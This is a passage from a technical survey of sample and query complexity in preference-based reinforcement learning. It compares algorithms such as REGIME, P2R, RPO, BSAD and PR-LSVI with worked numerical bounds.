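| π₂ and π₁ | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.33 |
| π₃ and π₁ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.83 |

In round 1 the score is the squared length of the difference, so REGIME picks π₂ and π₃. The matrix Σ becomes

[ 5 −2 ]
[ −2 2 ].

Comparing π₂ with π₃ gives information only about 2θ₁ − θ₂, which is 0 for both θ = (0, 0) and θ = (1, 2). People's answers therefore couldn't distinguish these two parameters, however often they repeated the comparison, even though all three policies are equally good under θ = (0, 0) while π₂ and π₃ both beat π₁ by 2 under θ = (1, 2). In round 2, REGIME picks π₂ and π₁, which tests θ₁ alone.

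So far nobody has labelled anything, and REGIME has not interacted with the environment since the oracle finished. REGIME now runs each chosen pair of policies once to collect N pairs of trajectories. People label all the pairs in one batch, in parallel if there are several people. REGIME then fits θ by maximum likelihood and returns the policy with the highest value in the model under the fitted reward. Zhan and colleagues note that any sample-efficient learning algorithm could replace this last step, given the fitted reward.

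The choice of trajectories doesn't depend on anyone's preference labels, so the same trajectories can be used for a second task, or for a second person with different preferences, as long as the reward is linear in the same features. Learning each new reward requires new labels but no new episodes.

### Why N labels are enough

Suppose first that the model is exact. Let π* be the best policy for the true θ, and π̂ the best for the estimate θ̂. Then

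V*(r) − V(π̂, r) ≤ ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ − θ̂⟩ ≤ ‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ.

The first inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π* under θ̂, and the second follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The loss is therefore small if the comparisons cover the difference between π* and π̂ well and θ̂ is accurate in the directions they cover.

In every round, REGIME chooses a pair that scores at least as high as the pair π* and π̂, and choosing it doesn't require π*. Scores can only fall as Σ grows, so the final score of π* and π̂ is at most the average score of the chosen pairs. A standard lemma bounds the sum of those N scores by 2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd)), where d is the number of features per step. The first factor is therefore of order √(Hd/N), up to logarithms.

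The second factor is of order κ√d, times powers of H and the bounds on the features and weights. People compare individual trajectories, whose features differ by chance from the expected features in Σ. Zhan and colleagues control that difference with a lemma from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021).

For their full theorem, let L bound the length of each step's feature vector and B the length of each step's weight vector. REGIME returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ if λ is at least 4HL² and the number of labels is at least of order

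λκ²B²L²H⁴d²·log(1/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms. The model must also satisfy

ε′ ≤ ε / (6BL·√(H⁵d·log N)).

With B = L = 1, ten steps, ten features and log N = 25, this requires an ε′ of about 0.0000033, whereas 0.0018 was enough for planning alone. The number of episodes grows with 1/ε′², so the stricter requirement multiplies the exploration bound by about 300,000. With 20 states and four actions, S²AH/ε′² rises from 4.8 × 10⁹ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Theorem constants are often pessimistic, but choosing comparisons inside a model clearly requires a much more accurate model than planning for a known reward does.

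### When separate counts save labels

Pacchiano and colleagues had already studied the same kind of preference data. Their algorithm, LPbRL, keeps a set of policies that could still be the best, given its uncertainty about the reward and the transitions. In each round it picks the two policies in this set whose comparison is most uncertain, runs both, asks a person which trajectory is better, and updates its estimates of the reward and the transitions.

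They bound the regret, the total value the learner gives up over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, their bound for unknown transitions is of order

κd√T + H^(3/2)·√(SAdTH) + HS·√(AdTH).

(The abstract prints a different expression without κ.) Dividing by T gives the average loss of a policy drawn from the run. Setting this to ε and dropping the powers of H gives the count that Zhan and colleagues attribute to LPbRL:

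| Algorithm | Trajectory pairs | Preference queries |
|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

LPbRL requires a label in every round, including rounds it needs mainly to learn the transitions. REGIME learns the transitions before collecting any labels. Its query count matches the one that follows from Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for known transitions, and neither count contains S or A.

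The comparison is imperfect. Pacchiano and colleagues allow trajectory features that don't break down into steps, and they compare the learner with policies that can depend on the full history. Their algorithm also limits losses during learning, whereas REGIME will run a very poor policy if that produces an informative comparison between trajectories.

The ratio of the two query bounds is 1 + S²A/(κ²d). The table gives this ratio for four actions and ten features, with κ calculated from the reward range as before.

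| Reward range | κ | Label saving with 20 states | Label saving with 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.09 | 7.2 times | about 15,500 times |
| 5 | 150.4 | under 1% | 18.7 times |
| 10 | 22,028 | negligible | about 0.1% |

These are ratios of upper bounds without constants or powers of H, so they show when the saving could be large but do not predict experimental results. The saving is large when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple and has a small range. When the range is large, estimating the reward takes so many labels that having people also answer questions during exploration adds little to the total.

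The query bound can depend on S and A only through d. With one feature for every state-action pair, d is SA, and the number of labels grows as S²A².

Zhan and colleagues reduce κ in a variant that asks people to compare two actions in the same state. People judge each action by the reward that would follow under optimal play, so κ depends on the largest loss from a single wrong action. If a trajectory can earn up to 10 but no single mistake loses more than 1, κ falls from 22,028 to about 5. The variant assumes that the advantage of each action is linear in known features, and that people can judge how well someone could recover from a mistake. Its theorem also assumes that the transitions are known, though Zhan and colleagues say that a reward-free oracle could supply them.

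### Searching over pairs of policies

Besides its exploration assumption, REGIME assumes that it can find the exact maximum of the score over all pairs of policies in every round. The theorem doesn't account for the computation this requires.

Planning backwards from the last step relies on the rewards at different steps adding up. The score of a pair is a squared length, which isn't a sum of separate scores for each step. Suppose there is only one state, with two actions whose features are +1 and −1. For a pair of deterministic policies, the difference at each step is −2, 0 or 2, and the score is highest when every difference is 2 or −2. REGIME then has to choose a sign for each step. The contribution of one sign depends on the others, because earlier comparisons have linked the steps in Σ. With 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of signs.

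For arbitrary matrices, this sign problem includes max-cut, a standard NP-hard problem. The matrices that arise in REGIME might be easier, and the one-state example doesn't prove that they are hard. But more states only add to the choices, and working backwards no longer solves the problem even with a perfect model.

An approximate maximum would be enough for the proof. If every chosen pair had a length ‖φ̂(π₀) − φ̂(π₁)‖_{Σ⁻¹} of at least half the maximum, the bound on the first factor would double and the number of labels would quadruple. (This follows from the argument above but isn't in the paper.) The learner would still need an efficient way to guarantee that approximation. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search by exploring with randomised reward estimates, which lets them use a PAC oracle instead.

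### Estimating features without a model

Zhan and colleagues write that their oracle "may be excessively strong for linear MDPs". Estimating the probability of every next state could take more episodes as S grows, even though regression on d features is enough to predict values.

But REGIME uses the model only to calculate a policy's expected features. The expected value of feature j at step h is the policy's value under a reward that equals that feature at step h and zero at every other step. There are Hd such rewards, so a learner that can evaluate the policy under each of them can find all the policy's expected features without estimating transition probabilities.

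A version called REGIME-lin does this. It first collects K trajectories with the method of Wang, Du and colleagues, whose learner seeks out feature directions it hasn't explored. It then estimates the expected features of every policy in a chosen class by regression on those trajectories, and chooses pairs as before. The number of labels stays at order κ²d²/ε², leaving out H and the bounds on features and weights. The number of exploration episodes is of order

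H⁹d⁵·log(𝒩)/ε²,

again leaving out the bounds on features and weights. Here 𝒩 measures the size of the policy class. Neither count contains S.

The policy class has to be restricted, because log 𝒩 could be enormous for an arbitrary class. Zhan and colleagues use policies that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the action's features. They prove that some policy in this class comes within ε of the best policy overall. At the accuracy the theorem requires, log 𝒩 for this class is of order H²d up to logarithmic factors, so the exploration bound becomes H¹¹d⁶/ε².

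With ten steps, ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁹, compared with 10¹¹ for the bound by Wang, Du and colleagues for planning under every linear reward. Part of the difference is that REGIME-lin needs accurate features for every policy in the class, including bad ones, because it may use any of them in a comparison, while a planner only has to find a good policy for the reward it receives. Removing S is a gain, but REGIME-lin still has to maximise the score over all pairs.

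### Asking whether an action is good

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) use reward-free exploration before asking a teacher whether single actions in particular states are good or bad. The true reward is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The teacher can make mistakes but must answer correctly with probability above 1/2 + Δ for every state and action.

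Their learner has a class of functions that might describe the teacher's answers. From the state-action pairs it has recorded, it repeatedly picks the one on which two of these functions can differ most while nearly matching on every pair already picked. Once it has enough questions, it sends them all to the teacher at once. Like REGIME, it doesn't need earlier answers to choose the next question.

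The number of questions is of order

H·D²/Δ²,

up to logarithms, where D measures the complexity of the function class and is at most of order d for linear and logistic models with d features. It doesn't depend on ε. Once the learner has estimated the teacher's probability of answering "good" to within Δ, it knows which side of 1/2 the true probability is on, and hence the exact reward. More questions wouldn't make the reward any more accurate. In REGIME the weights are real numbers, and making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound on labels by 100.

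The margin Δ therefore matters a great deal. If the teacher is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3 and 1/Δ² is about 11. If the teacher is right only 51% of the time about even one borderline action, Δ is 0.01 and 1/Δ² is 10,000. Graded rewards would create many such borderline cases, although Kong and Yang also describe extensions to several reward levels and to a weaker noise condition.

In a finite environment their algorithm needs on the order of

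H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε

episodes. The leading term has one factor of S, not two, because the theorem, like the one for UCBZero, covers a fixed list of tasks and not every possible reward. For linear MDPs, Kong and Yang have a bound without S, apart from logarithms, but they require all the features to be non-negative.

In a small simulation with a linear reward, the learner needed about 70 questions to find a 0.02-optimal policy, compared with about 200 when it didn't choose its questions actively. With Δ = 0.05, it found a 0.01-optimal policy after about 2,000 environment steps and 150 questions.

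### Learning without estimating a reward

A learner that only needs the best policy may not need an accurate reward everywhere. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) starts with stored preferences and uses its online phase to search for the best policy rather than to improve the reward model for its own sake. It measures success by simple Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall of the final policy under the learner's prior. It still models preferences with an unknown reward parameter θ.

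Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, don't estimate a reward. Their algorithm, BSAD, starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in every state at each step. To compare two actions in a state, it takes one of them and follows the policy it has already found for the remaining steps, then does the same with the other. It finishes a step once every state has an action that people prefer to each alternative with high confidence.

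BSAD reaches those states through reward-free exploration, using a modified version of UCBZero for the steps before the one it is working on. It therefore needs to cover the states but does not need to plan for arbitrary rewards.

People compare batches of M trajectories because comparing single trajectories can favor the wrong action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0.9 otherwise, while another always gives 1. The first is better on average, at 1.81 against 1, but a single trajectory from it beats one from the second only 10% of the time. A batch of four wins 34% of the time, and a batch of seven wins 52%. Zhang, Wei and Ying prove that a batch size of order D²/Δ_min² is always enough, where D is now the largest total reward and Δ_min is the smallest loss from a wrong action.

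The main analysis assumes that the person always picks the batch with the higher average reward. When such a person compares two fixed trajectories, the choice reveals little about how much their rewards differ. Comparing batches reveals more, because the person weighs rare large rewards against common small ones when judging the average. The method depends on people being able to make that judgment.

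With high probability, BSAD finds an exactly optimal policy within a number of episodes of order

SA³H³M·log(1/δ)/(g·p)²,

up to logarithms. Here g is the smallest margin above 1/2 with which the best action wins, and p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest state to reach. If that state is reachable only once in a million episodes, 1/p² is 10¹². The ordinary reward-free guarantee ignores such a state, but BSAD has to find the best action there too. If a state is unreachable, the theorem doesn't apply.

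BSAD collects one preference label for every 2M episodes, so the number of labels grows with the number of episodes. It must also identify the best action separately in every state, whereas REGIME can apply what it learns about a feature wherever that feature appears. Because BSAD has no reward model, it avoids the errors of fitting one but cannot share labels between states in this way.

Zhang, Wei and Ying tested BSAD in a two-step environment based on the gamble above. With batches of two or four, it converged to the worse policy. With larger batches it found the best one, almost as quickly as an ordinary learner that observed the rewards. BSAD ran in 171 milliseconds on average, compared with 4,614 for their implementation of REGIME, which used UCBZero for exploration. They attribute the difference to fitting a reward model. A reward model has little to generalise across in an environment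 this small, so the test favours methods without one.

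## Preference learning that assumes a PAC oracle

A PAC oracle needs a reward function before it can explore, and in RLHF that function can come only from people's answers. REGIME avoids the problem by exploring without a reward. An algorithm that assumes a PAC oracle can instead run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and label rewards as that algorithm requests them. Alternatively, it can guess a complete reward function, call the oracle to find a good policy for that guess, and use people's answers to improve the next one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call the subroutine in both designs a "PAC-RL oracle", although it must work with reward labels supplied on request in the first design and is given a complete reward function in the second.

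### Labelling rewards on request

The first design is P2R, the preference-to-reward interface that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. An ordinary algorithm runs as it would in an environment with rewards, and P2R supplies the labels. P2R starts with one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy and a class of reward functions that contains the true one. It keeps a confidence set, which consists of the functions in the class that fit people's answers so far. When the algorithm requests a label for a trajectory τ, P2R follows three rules:

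1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. If every function in the confidence set gives nearly the same value for r(τ) − r(τ₀), with a spread below 2ε₀, it returns one of those values and asks nobody.
3. Otherwise, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. P2R reads the reward gap off the preference curve from the share of wins and returns that gap as the label. It then drops every function whose squared errors on the gaps measured so far add up to more than ε₀²/4.

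All labels are relative to τ₀, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

Suppose the reward is linear in two features and τ₀ has features (0, 0). People compare τ₀ with a trajectory whose features are (1, 0) and with one whose features are (0, 1). If both measured reward gaps are correct to within 0.01, P2R can label a trajectory with features (3, 2) to within 0.05 without another comparison.

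For other classes of reward, the relevant quantity is the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories such that, for each one, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but clearly disagree on this one. For linear rewards it equals the number of features up to logarithmic factors, so d denotes both. Whenever P2R queries τ, some function in the confidence set fits all the earlier answers but is wrong about τ by more than ε₀. The trajectories that people see therefore form such a sequence, so there are at most d of them, however many episodes the algorithm runs.

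P2R needs many answers for each of these trajectories because it must measure each reward gap to within ε₀/(4√d). That accuracy keeps the sum of d squared errors below the threshold, so the true reward stays in the confidence set. The share of wins among m answers is accurate to about 1/√m, so where the preference curve has slope α, the error in the reward gap is about 1/(α√m). Each trajectory therefore needs on the order of d/(α²ε₀²) answers, and all d trajectories together need on the order of d²/(α²ε₀²).

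### How much error the algorithm tolerates

P2R's labels are only approximately right, so the algorithm that receives them has to tolerate small errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, when every reward label is off by up to g(ε). Suppose such an algorithm needs C(ε, δ) episodes. Their main theorem states that with P2R it learns an ε-optimal policy from preferences with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using the same C(ε, δ) episodes and on the order of

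d²/(α²·g(ε)²)

queries, up to logarithms. Apart from the single episode that produces τ₀, learning from preferences takes no additional environment data.

Any finite-state PAC algorithm is ε/(4H)-robust if it is run with target accuracy ε/2 instead of ε, which multiplies a 1/ε² bound on episodes by four. If each step's reward is off by at most ε/(4H), the value of any policy changes by at most ε/4. By the three-bracket argument, a policy that is ε/2-optimal for the perturbed reward is then ε-optimal for the true one.

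This short argument treats the perturbed reward as a fixed function, but P2R's label for an action depends on earlier comparisons, and hence on the learner's own data. A PAC guarantee for each fixed reward doesn't cover that case, as the example with 1,000 end states showed. P2R therefore needs slightly more than the PAC guarantee, because the definition of robustness has to allow errors that depend on the data. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this dependence. It is probably harmless for the usual finite-state algorithms, whose proofs compare the learner's estimates with the optimal values under the true reward.

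For algorithms with no natural robustness, Wang and colleagues offer a general conversion that replaces each reward r with a random one that is 2H with probability 1/2 + r/(4H) and −2H otherwise, so that the average is still r. Changing r by 1/C then changes the probability of each outcome so little that, over C episodes, the probability of failure grows by at most a factor of e. This argument also works when the errors depend on earlier data. However, g(ε) shrinks to 1/C, so the query bound grows as C². With C = 8 million, ten features and a reward range of 1, the bound is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ queries. Wang and colleagues' claim that the number of queries does not scale with the algorithm's sample complexity therefore holds only for algorithms that tolerate much larger errors.

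The query bound can still depend on the difficulty of the environment through g. GOLF, an algorithm for environments with a low Bellman–eluder dimension D, tolerates errors of order ε/(H√D), so using it gives a query bound of order D·d²H²/(α²ε²).

P2R also has to know the preference curve, not just that its slope is at least α. Wang and colleagues show why with three end states, where people prefer s1 to s2 70% of the time, s2 to s3 80% of the time and s1 to s3 90.3% of the time. A logistic curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight segments fits them just as well, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let one action lead to s1 with probability 0.61 and to s3 otherwise, while a second action always leads to s2. The second action is better under the logistic curve and the first is better under the other, so even unlimited answers can't settle which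 to choose. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round. With those numbers, the second action would be better under both curves.)

### When the interface saves questions

UCBVI-BF, a standard algorithm for finite environments, needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. If each state-action pair has its own unknown reward, d is SA, and P2R needs on the order of H²S²A²/(α²ε²) preference queries. The table gives both bounds, without constants and logarithms, for four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and 1/α = 5.09, the value for a reward range of 1. The rows with ten features use the same theorem with a smaller d.

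| States | Form of the reward | Environment episodes | Preference queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One number per state-action pair | 8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | Ten features | 8 × 10⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1,000 | One number per state-action pair | 4 × 10⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | Ten features | 4 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |

In the first row, the bound on questions is about 20 times the number of steps the learner takes in the environment. A smaller ε doesn't change this ratio, because both columns grow as 1/ε². P2R saves human effort when the reward is much simpler than the environment, as in the last row.

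With ten features, each of about ten comparisons must also be repeated some 2.6 million times, and the theorem assumes the answers are independent. Different people might give roughly independent answers, but one person asked the same question repeatedly would probably give the same answer each time. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt about an extension in which a person ranks many copies of two items at once.

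Wang and colleagues considered two simpler designs and rejected both. The first asks people about every sample, so the number of labels grows with the number of episodes, and training has to stop at each iteration until the answers arrive. The second learns a full reward function before running the reinforcement learning algorithm. They object that, without a good existing dataset, collecting trajectories to learn that function means solving an exploration problem "at least as hard as RL itself". REGIME uses its reward-free oracle for that exploration. In P2R, the trajectories that need labels come from the algorithm's own exploration, so the reward only has to be accurate where the algorithm goes. The drawback, as in the hallway example, is that a second person with different preferences may require new episodes as well as new labels.

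### One reward per action or one per trajectory

The finite-state bound requires people to compare pairs of single state-action steps. UCBVI-BF needs a reward for every step it takes, so P2R has to treat a single state and action as a very short trajectory. People then judge only the immediate reward of an action, whereas in REGIME's variant with action comparisons they also judge what the action leads to.

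When people compare whole trajectories, P2R can return only the total reward for each episode. If a ten-step episode has a total of 7 and each step is worth 0 or 1, there are 120 ways to assign the rewards to steps. UCBVI-BF can't divide the total among the steps, so the bound of H²S²A²/(α²ε²) queries doesn't carry over to trajectory comparisons. P2R then needs a different subroutine that learns from a single reward per trajectory.

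Wang and colleagues use a modified version of OMLE, an algorithm that keeps a set of environment models and reward functions consistent with its data. In each round it finds the policy and the model from this set that together give the highest value, runs that policy and updates the set. It tolerates errors of order ε/√d, so with P2R it needs on the order of d³/(α²ε²) queries. Wang and colleagues say that the finite-state method is computationally efficient, but don't claim this for the OMLE method.

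They suspect that the cubic dependence on d comes from treating the algorithm as a black box. Their alternative, P-OMLE, builds the preferences into OMLE and chooses reward functions by their likelihood given people's answers. The reward's contribution to the query bound falls to d·log|ℛ|·H²/(α²ε²), where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. For a fine grid of linear rewards, log|ℛ| is roughly proportional to d, so the contribution grows as about d² instead of d³. But P-OMLE requires a query in every round, so its query bound also includes a term for learning the transitions.

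Learning from total rewards can be much harder than learning from step-by-step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem with known transitions, where the reward is a generalized linear function of d features (a fixed curve applied to a linear score). Known algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² episodes when they observe a reward after each step, but any algorithm that observes only the total needs a number exponential in d. So no interface can turn every algorithm for step-by-step rewards into an efficient one for trajectory comparisons. Linear rewards avoid this problem because the sum of linear functions is linear, with the same θ.

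Chen, Jia and colleagues also prove a positive result that doesn't require linear rewards. It assumes that the learner has classes of functions that contain the true rewards and optimal values, and that a completeness condition like RFOlive's holds. It also assumes a low coverability coefficient C_cov, which is the smallest coverage ratio that any fixed data distribution could achieve against all the policies under consideration. Jin and colleagues' dataset achieves a ratio of 2SAH, and in a finite environment C_cov is at most SA. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, on the order of

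C_cov·d·H³/ε²

episodes are enough, where d now measures the complexity of the function classes. An extension covers Bradley–Terry preferences with comparable efficiency.

Their algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together, preferring pairs that predict a high value while fitting the observed totals and each other. They show that the more obvious method, which first fits a reward to the totals and then explores optimistically as though the fit were correct, can in the worst case fail no matter how many episodes it runs. A wrong fit can keep the learner in a region where it never sees the data that would correct the error.

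### When no reward explains the answers

People's preferences may also be inconsistent with any reward. Suppose they prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No outcome is then best, but a policy that reaches each one a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any other policy. Wang and colleagues aim to find such a policy, called a von Neumann winner.

If preferences depend only on the final state, two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. After each pair of episodes, a person picks a winner. The winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. Each copy's reward depends on where the other ended up, and the other keeps changing its policy, so neither copy has a fixed reward function to learn. A PAC oracle is therefore not enough. The theorem instead assumes an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, which must do nearly as well as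 the best fixed policy even if an opponent changes the reward function in every episode. If its total shortfall over K episodes is at most b√K, then K = 16b²/ε² pairs of episodes suffice, with one question for each pair.

### Guessing a reward and calling the oracle

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), gives the oracle a whole reward function. It assumes that the reward at each step is linear in d features, so a single vector θ determines the reward of every action in every state. RPO keeps a matrix V, which is λ times the identity plus the sum of xxᵀ over all comparisons so far, where x is the difference in features between the two trajectories. Each of its T rounds has four steps:

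1. Draw a random vector θ̃ from a normal distribution centred at the current estimate θ̂, with covariance β²V⁻¹.
2. Call the PAC oracle with θ̃ as the reward, and take the policy it returns.
3. Run this policy and the one from the previous round once each, and ask a person which trajectory is better.
4. Add the answer to the data and refit θ̂ by logistic regression.

Here β is the radius of the confidence region for θ, and β² is of order κd up to logarithms. (The paper uses episodes of unlimited length with discounted rewards, but states that the results extend to a fixed number of steps.)

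The oracle must satisfy the plain PAC guarantee for every ε > 0, δ > 0 and θ, and must run in polynomial time. It receives a complete, error-free reward function, so it doesn't need to be robust to errors in the reward. People compare whole trajectories, but θ̃ assigns a reward to every step, so the oracle can be an ordinary algorithm for step-by-step rewards. The drawback is that RPO calls the oracle in every round, while P2R runs its algorithm once.

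"Every θ" includes some long vectors. With λ = 1, an early draw has a length of order √κ·d, which is about 120 for ten features and a reward range of 5. Finding an ε-optimal policy becomes harder as the rewards grow relative to ε. A λ of order κd would reduce the length to about √d times the bound on the true θ, without changing the order of the final result. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

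### Why a random draw can replace a search

An optimistic algorithm would choose the policy π that maximises

⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩ + β·‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹},

where π′ is the comparison policy. The first term is the estimated value. The second is an exploration bonus like the one in REGIME, and it causes the same difficulty. It is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action, and maximising a convex function over such a set is NP-hard in general.

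Once RPO has drawn θ̃, it only has to maximise ⟨θ̃, φ(π)⟩, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward. Exploration comes from the spread of the draws. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and all 100 comparisons so far have had the feature difference (2, 0). Then V has 401 and 1 on its diagonal, so the draws vary by about β/20 in the first coordinate and by β in the second. The oracle therefore returns policies with very different amounts of the second feature, and comparing them gives information about the weight that is least certain.

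The proof requires a high enough probability that the draw is at least as optimistic as the intractable search would be. Let f(θ) be the largest value advantage over π′ that any policy can achieve under θ. f is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Its maximum over the confidence region therefore lies on the boundary, and it never falls below its tangent. So any draw beyond the region's tangent plane at the maximising point gives a value of f at least as high. A normal draw falls that far out about 16% of the time, though the proof uses a looser bound of 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%. The comparison policy π′ comes from the previous round, so it can't depend on the current draw and change this probability.

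The resulting theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is of order

√(κd³T),

up to logarithms. Regret here counts the average shortfall of the two policies in each round. The three factors of √d have separate origins. One is the confidence radius β and one is the typical length of a d-dimensional normal draw. The third comes from the number of directions that the comparisons have to cover. An optimistic algorithm avoids the second factor, so randomisation costs √d in regret, or a factor of d in the number of rounds.

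This regret covers only the trajectories that people compare. The oracle may run many episodes with poor policies during each call, and the theorem's regret excludes those losses.

### Finding one good policy

To guarantee a good final policy, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues change the first step and centre the draws at zero instead of at θ̂. After T rounds they average all the estimates of θ and call the oracle once more on the average. The policy it returns is ε-optimal with high probability if T is of order

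κd³/ε²,

up to logarithms. Each round uses one preference query. The policies it runs along the way can be very poor, because the draws no longer favour rewards that people's answers support.

In the zero-centred version, the draws depend on V and β, neither of which depends on the labels. The algorithm could therefore collect all T pairs of trajectories before asking for any labels, though the paper doesn't mention this. This is reward-agnostic data collection, like REGIME's, except that it calls a PAC oracle on a series of random rewards instead of calling a reward-free oracle. The same pairs could be reused for a second person with different preferences, which would require new labels and one more call to the oracle.

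The table compares query bounds for ten features and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, logarithms, powers of H and the bounds on features and weights. The P2R column assumes trajectory comparisons with OMLE.

| Reward range | RPO, κd³/ε² | REGIME, κ²d²/ε² | P2R, κ²d³/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 × 10⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹³ |

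RPO's bound is lower than REGIME's when κ exceeds d. This advantage comes from a sharper confidence region for logistic regression, published in 2024, in which the error in θ grows with √κ instead of κ. It has little to do with the choice of oracle, and the same confidence region would probably improve REGIME's bound as well.

The short formula omits very large constants, which appear in the inequality at the end of the RPO proof. For ten features, a reward range of 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, λ = 1 and a θ of length at most 1, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds, while the short formula gives 510,000. The 8.6% probability alone accounts for a factor of about 137, and much of the rest comes from logarithms that multiply one another. In the paper's simulation, described later, at most 150 comparisons were enough, so the proof is far too pessimistic to predict how many questions a real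 run would need.

### Asking in batches

The version of RPO described so far has to wait for a preference label in every round. A second version collects a batch of trajectory pairs without requesting labels, and ends the batch when the determinant of V, computed as if people had labelled every pair, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. The volume of the confidence region is inversely proportional to the square root of this determinant, so with C = 1 a batch ends once its labels could shrink that volume by about 29%.

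The algorithm may need labels for only some of the pairs in the batch. A greedy rule repeatedly picks the pair that would raise the determinant most, and it may pick the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the level that labelling every pair once would give, or when it has made as many picks as there are pairs in the batch. This is an approximate form of D-optimal design, a standard method for choosing informative experiments. People can then label all the selected pairs in parallel.

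The regret bound grows only by a factor of √(1 + C) and other constants, and the number of batches is at most

(d / log(1 + C)) · log(1 + TM²/(λd)),

where M bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector. With ten features, C = 1, M = 1, λ = 2 and 10,000 rounds, people answer questions on at most 89 occasions. (The proof takes it for granted that the greedy choice raises the determinant at least as much as labelling the whole batch would. The rule doesn't strictly guarantee this, but labelling the whole batch whenever the greedy choice falls short would repair the argument.)

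The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels. Under a 2023 lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, regret of order √T requires on the order of T queries in the worst case, so any saving from the greedy rule depends on the problem. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call this the first method that lets people answer in parallel in online preference-based learning, although REGIME already sends out all its questions at once. Batching helps only the people answering, because the algorithm still draws a new θ̃ and calls the oracle in every round, with one further call per batch to update the comparison policy.

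### Proving the exploration instead of assuming it

Randomisation can also handle the exploration that RPO leaves to its oracle. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, prove a bound for linear MDPs without assuming a reinforcement learning oracle. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, draws a random θ̃ around its estimate of the reward, much as RPO does. It then works backwards from the last step, uses regression to estimate the value of the next state, and adds random noise to those estimates too. The noise in the reward makes the learner explore to reduce its uncertainty about people's preferences, and the noise in the values does the same for transitions. Where there is too little data for reliable regression, the algorithm replaces its estimate of future reward with the maximum possible.

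People's answers provide information only about the total rewards of trajectories, so the spread of θ̃ has to reflect uncertainty about whole trajectories. But θ̃ still defines a reward for each step, so the learner can plan backwards from the last step. With finitely many actions and Bradley–Terry preferences, the running time is polynomial in d, H and A. Wu and Sun say that no earlier algorithm for preference feedback combined polynomial running time with regret that grows more slowly than T, even for finite environments.

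PR-LSVI also decides when to ask. It draws two random reward vectors and calculates how much they disagree, on average, about the gap between the two trajectories. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold u, it asks a person. Otherwise it moves on. Up to logarithms, the regret and the number of queries are of order

u·T√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ and d⁴γ⁴/u²,

where γ² is κ plus the squared bound on the length of θ. A threshold of 1/√T gives regret that grows as √T but may require a question in nearly every round. A threshold of T^(−1/4) reduces the number of questions to order √T and raises the regret to order T^(3/4). The lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in T, though the other factors may be loose.

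Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe their d^(3/2) as an improvement on the d³ in this regret bound, but the two bounds measure different things. Wu and Sun's includes everything the learner loses while it finds out how the environment works, whereas RPO's excludes what happens inside the oracle.

Including those losses makes the guarantee weak at realistic problem sizes. With ten features, ten steps and γ = 2.3, roughly the value for a reward range of 1, the term that doesn't depend on T is about 10¹⁵. The learner can lose at most about 2 per round in that case, so for the first several hundred trillion rounds the bound exceeds the most the learner could lose.

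For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun propose a Bayesian algorithm that draws a transition model and a reward function from the posterior, the learner's distribution over models given its data, and computes the best policy for that pair. The algorithm needs no exploration oracle either, but it assumes that the learner can compute the posterior and plan in the model it draws. Its guarantees hold on average over a known prior.

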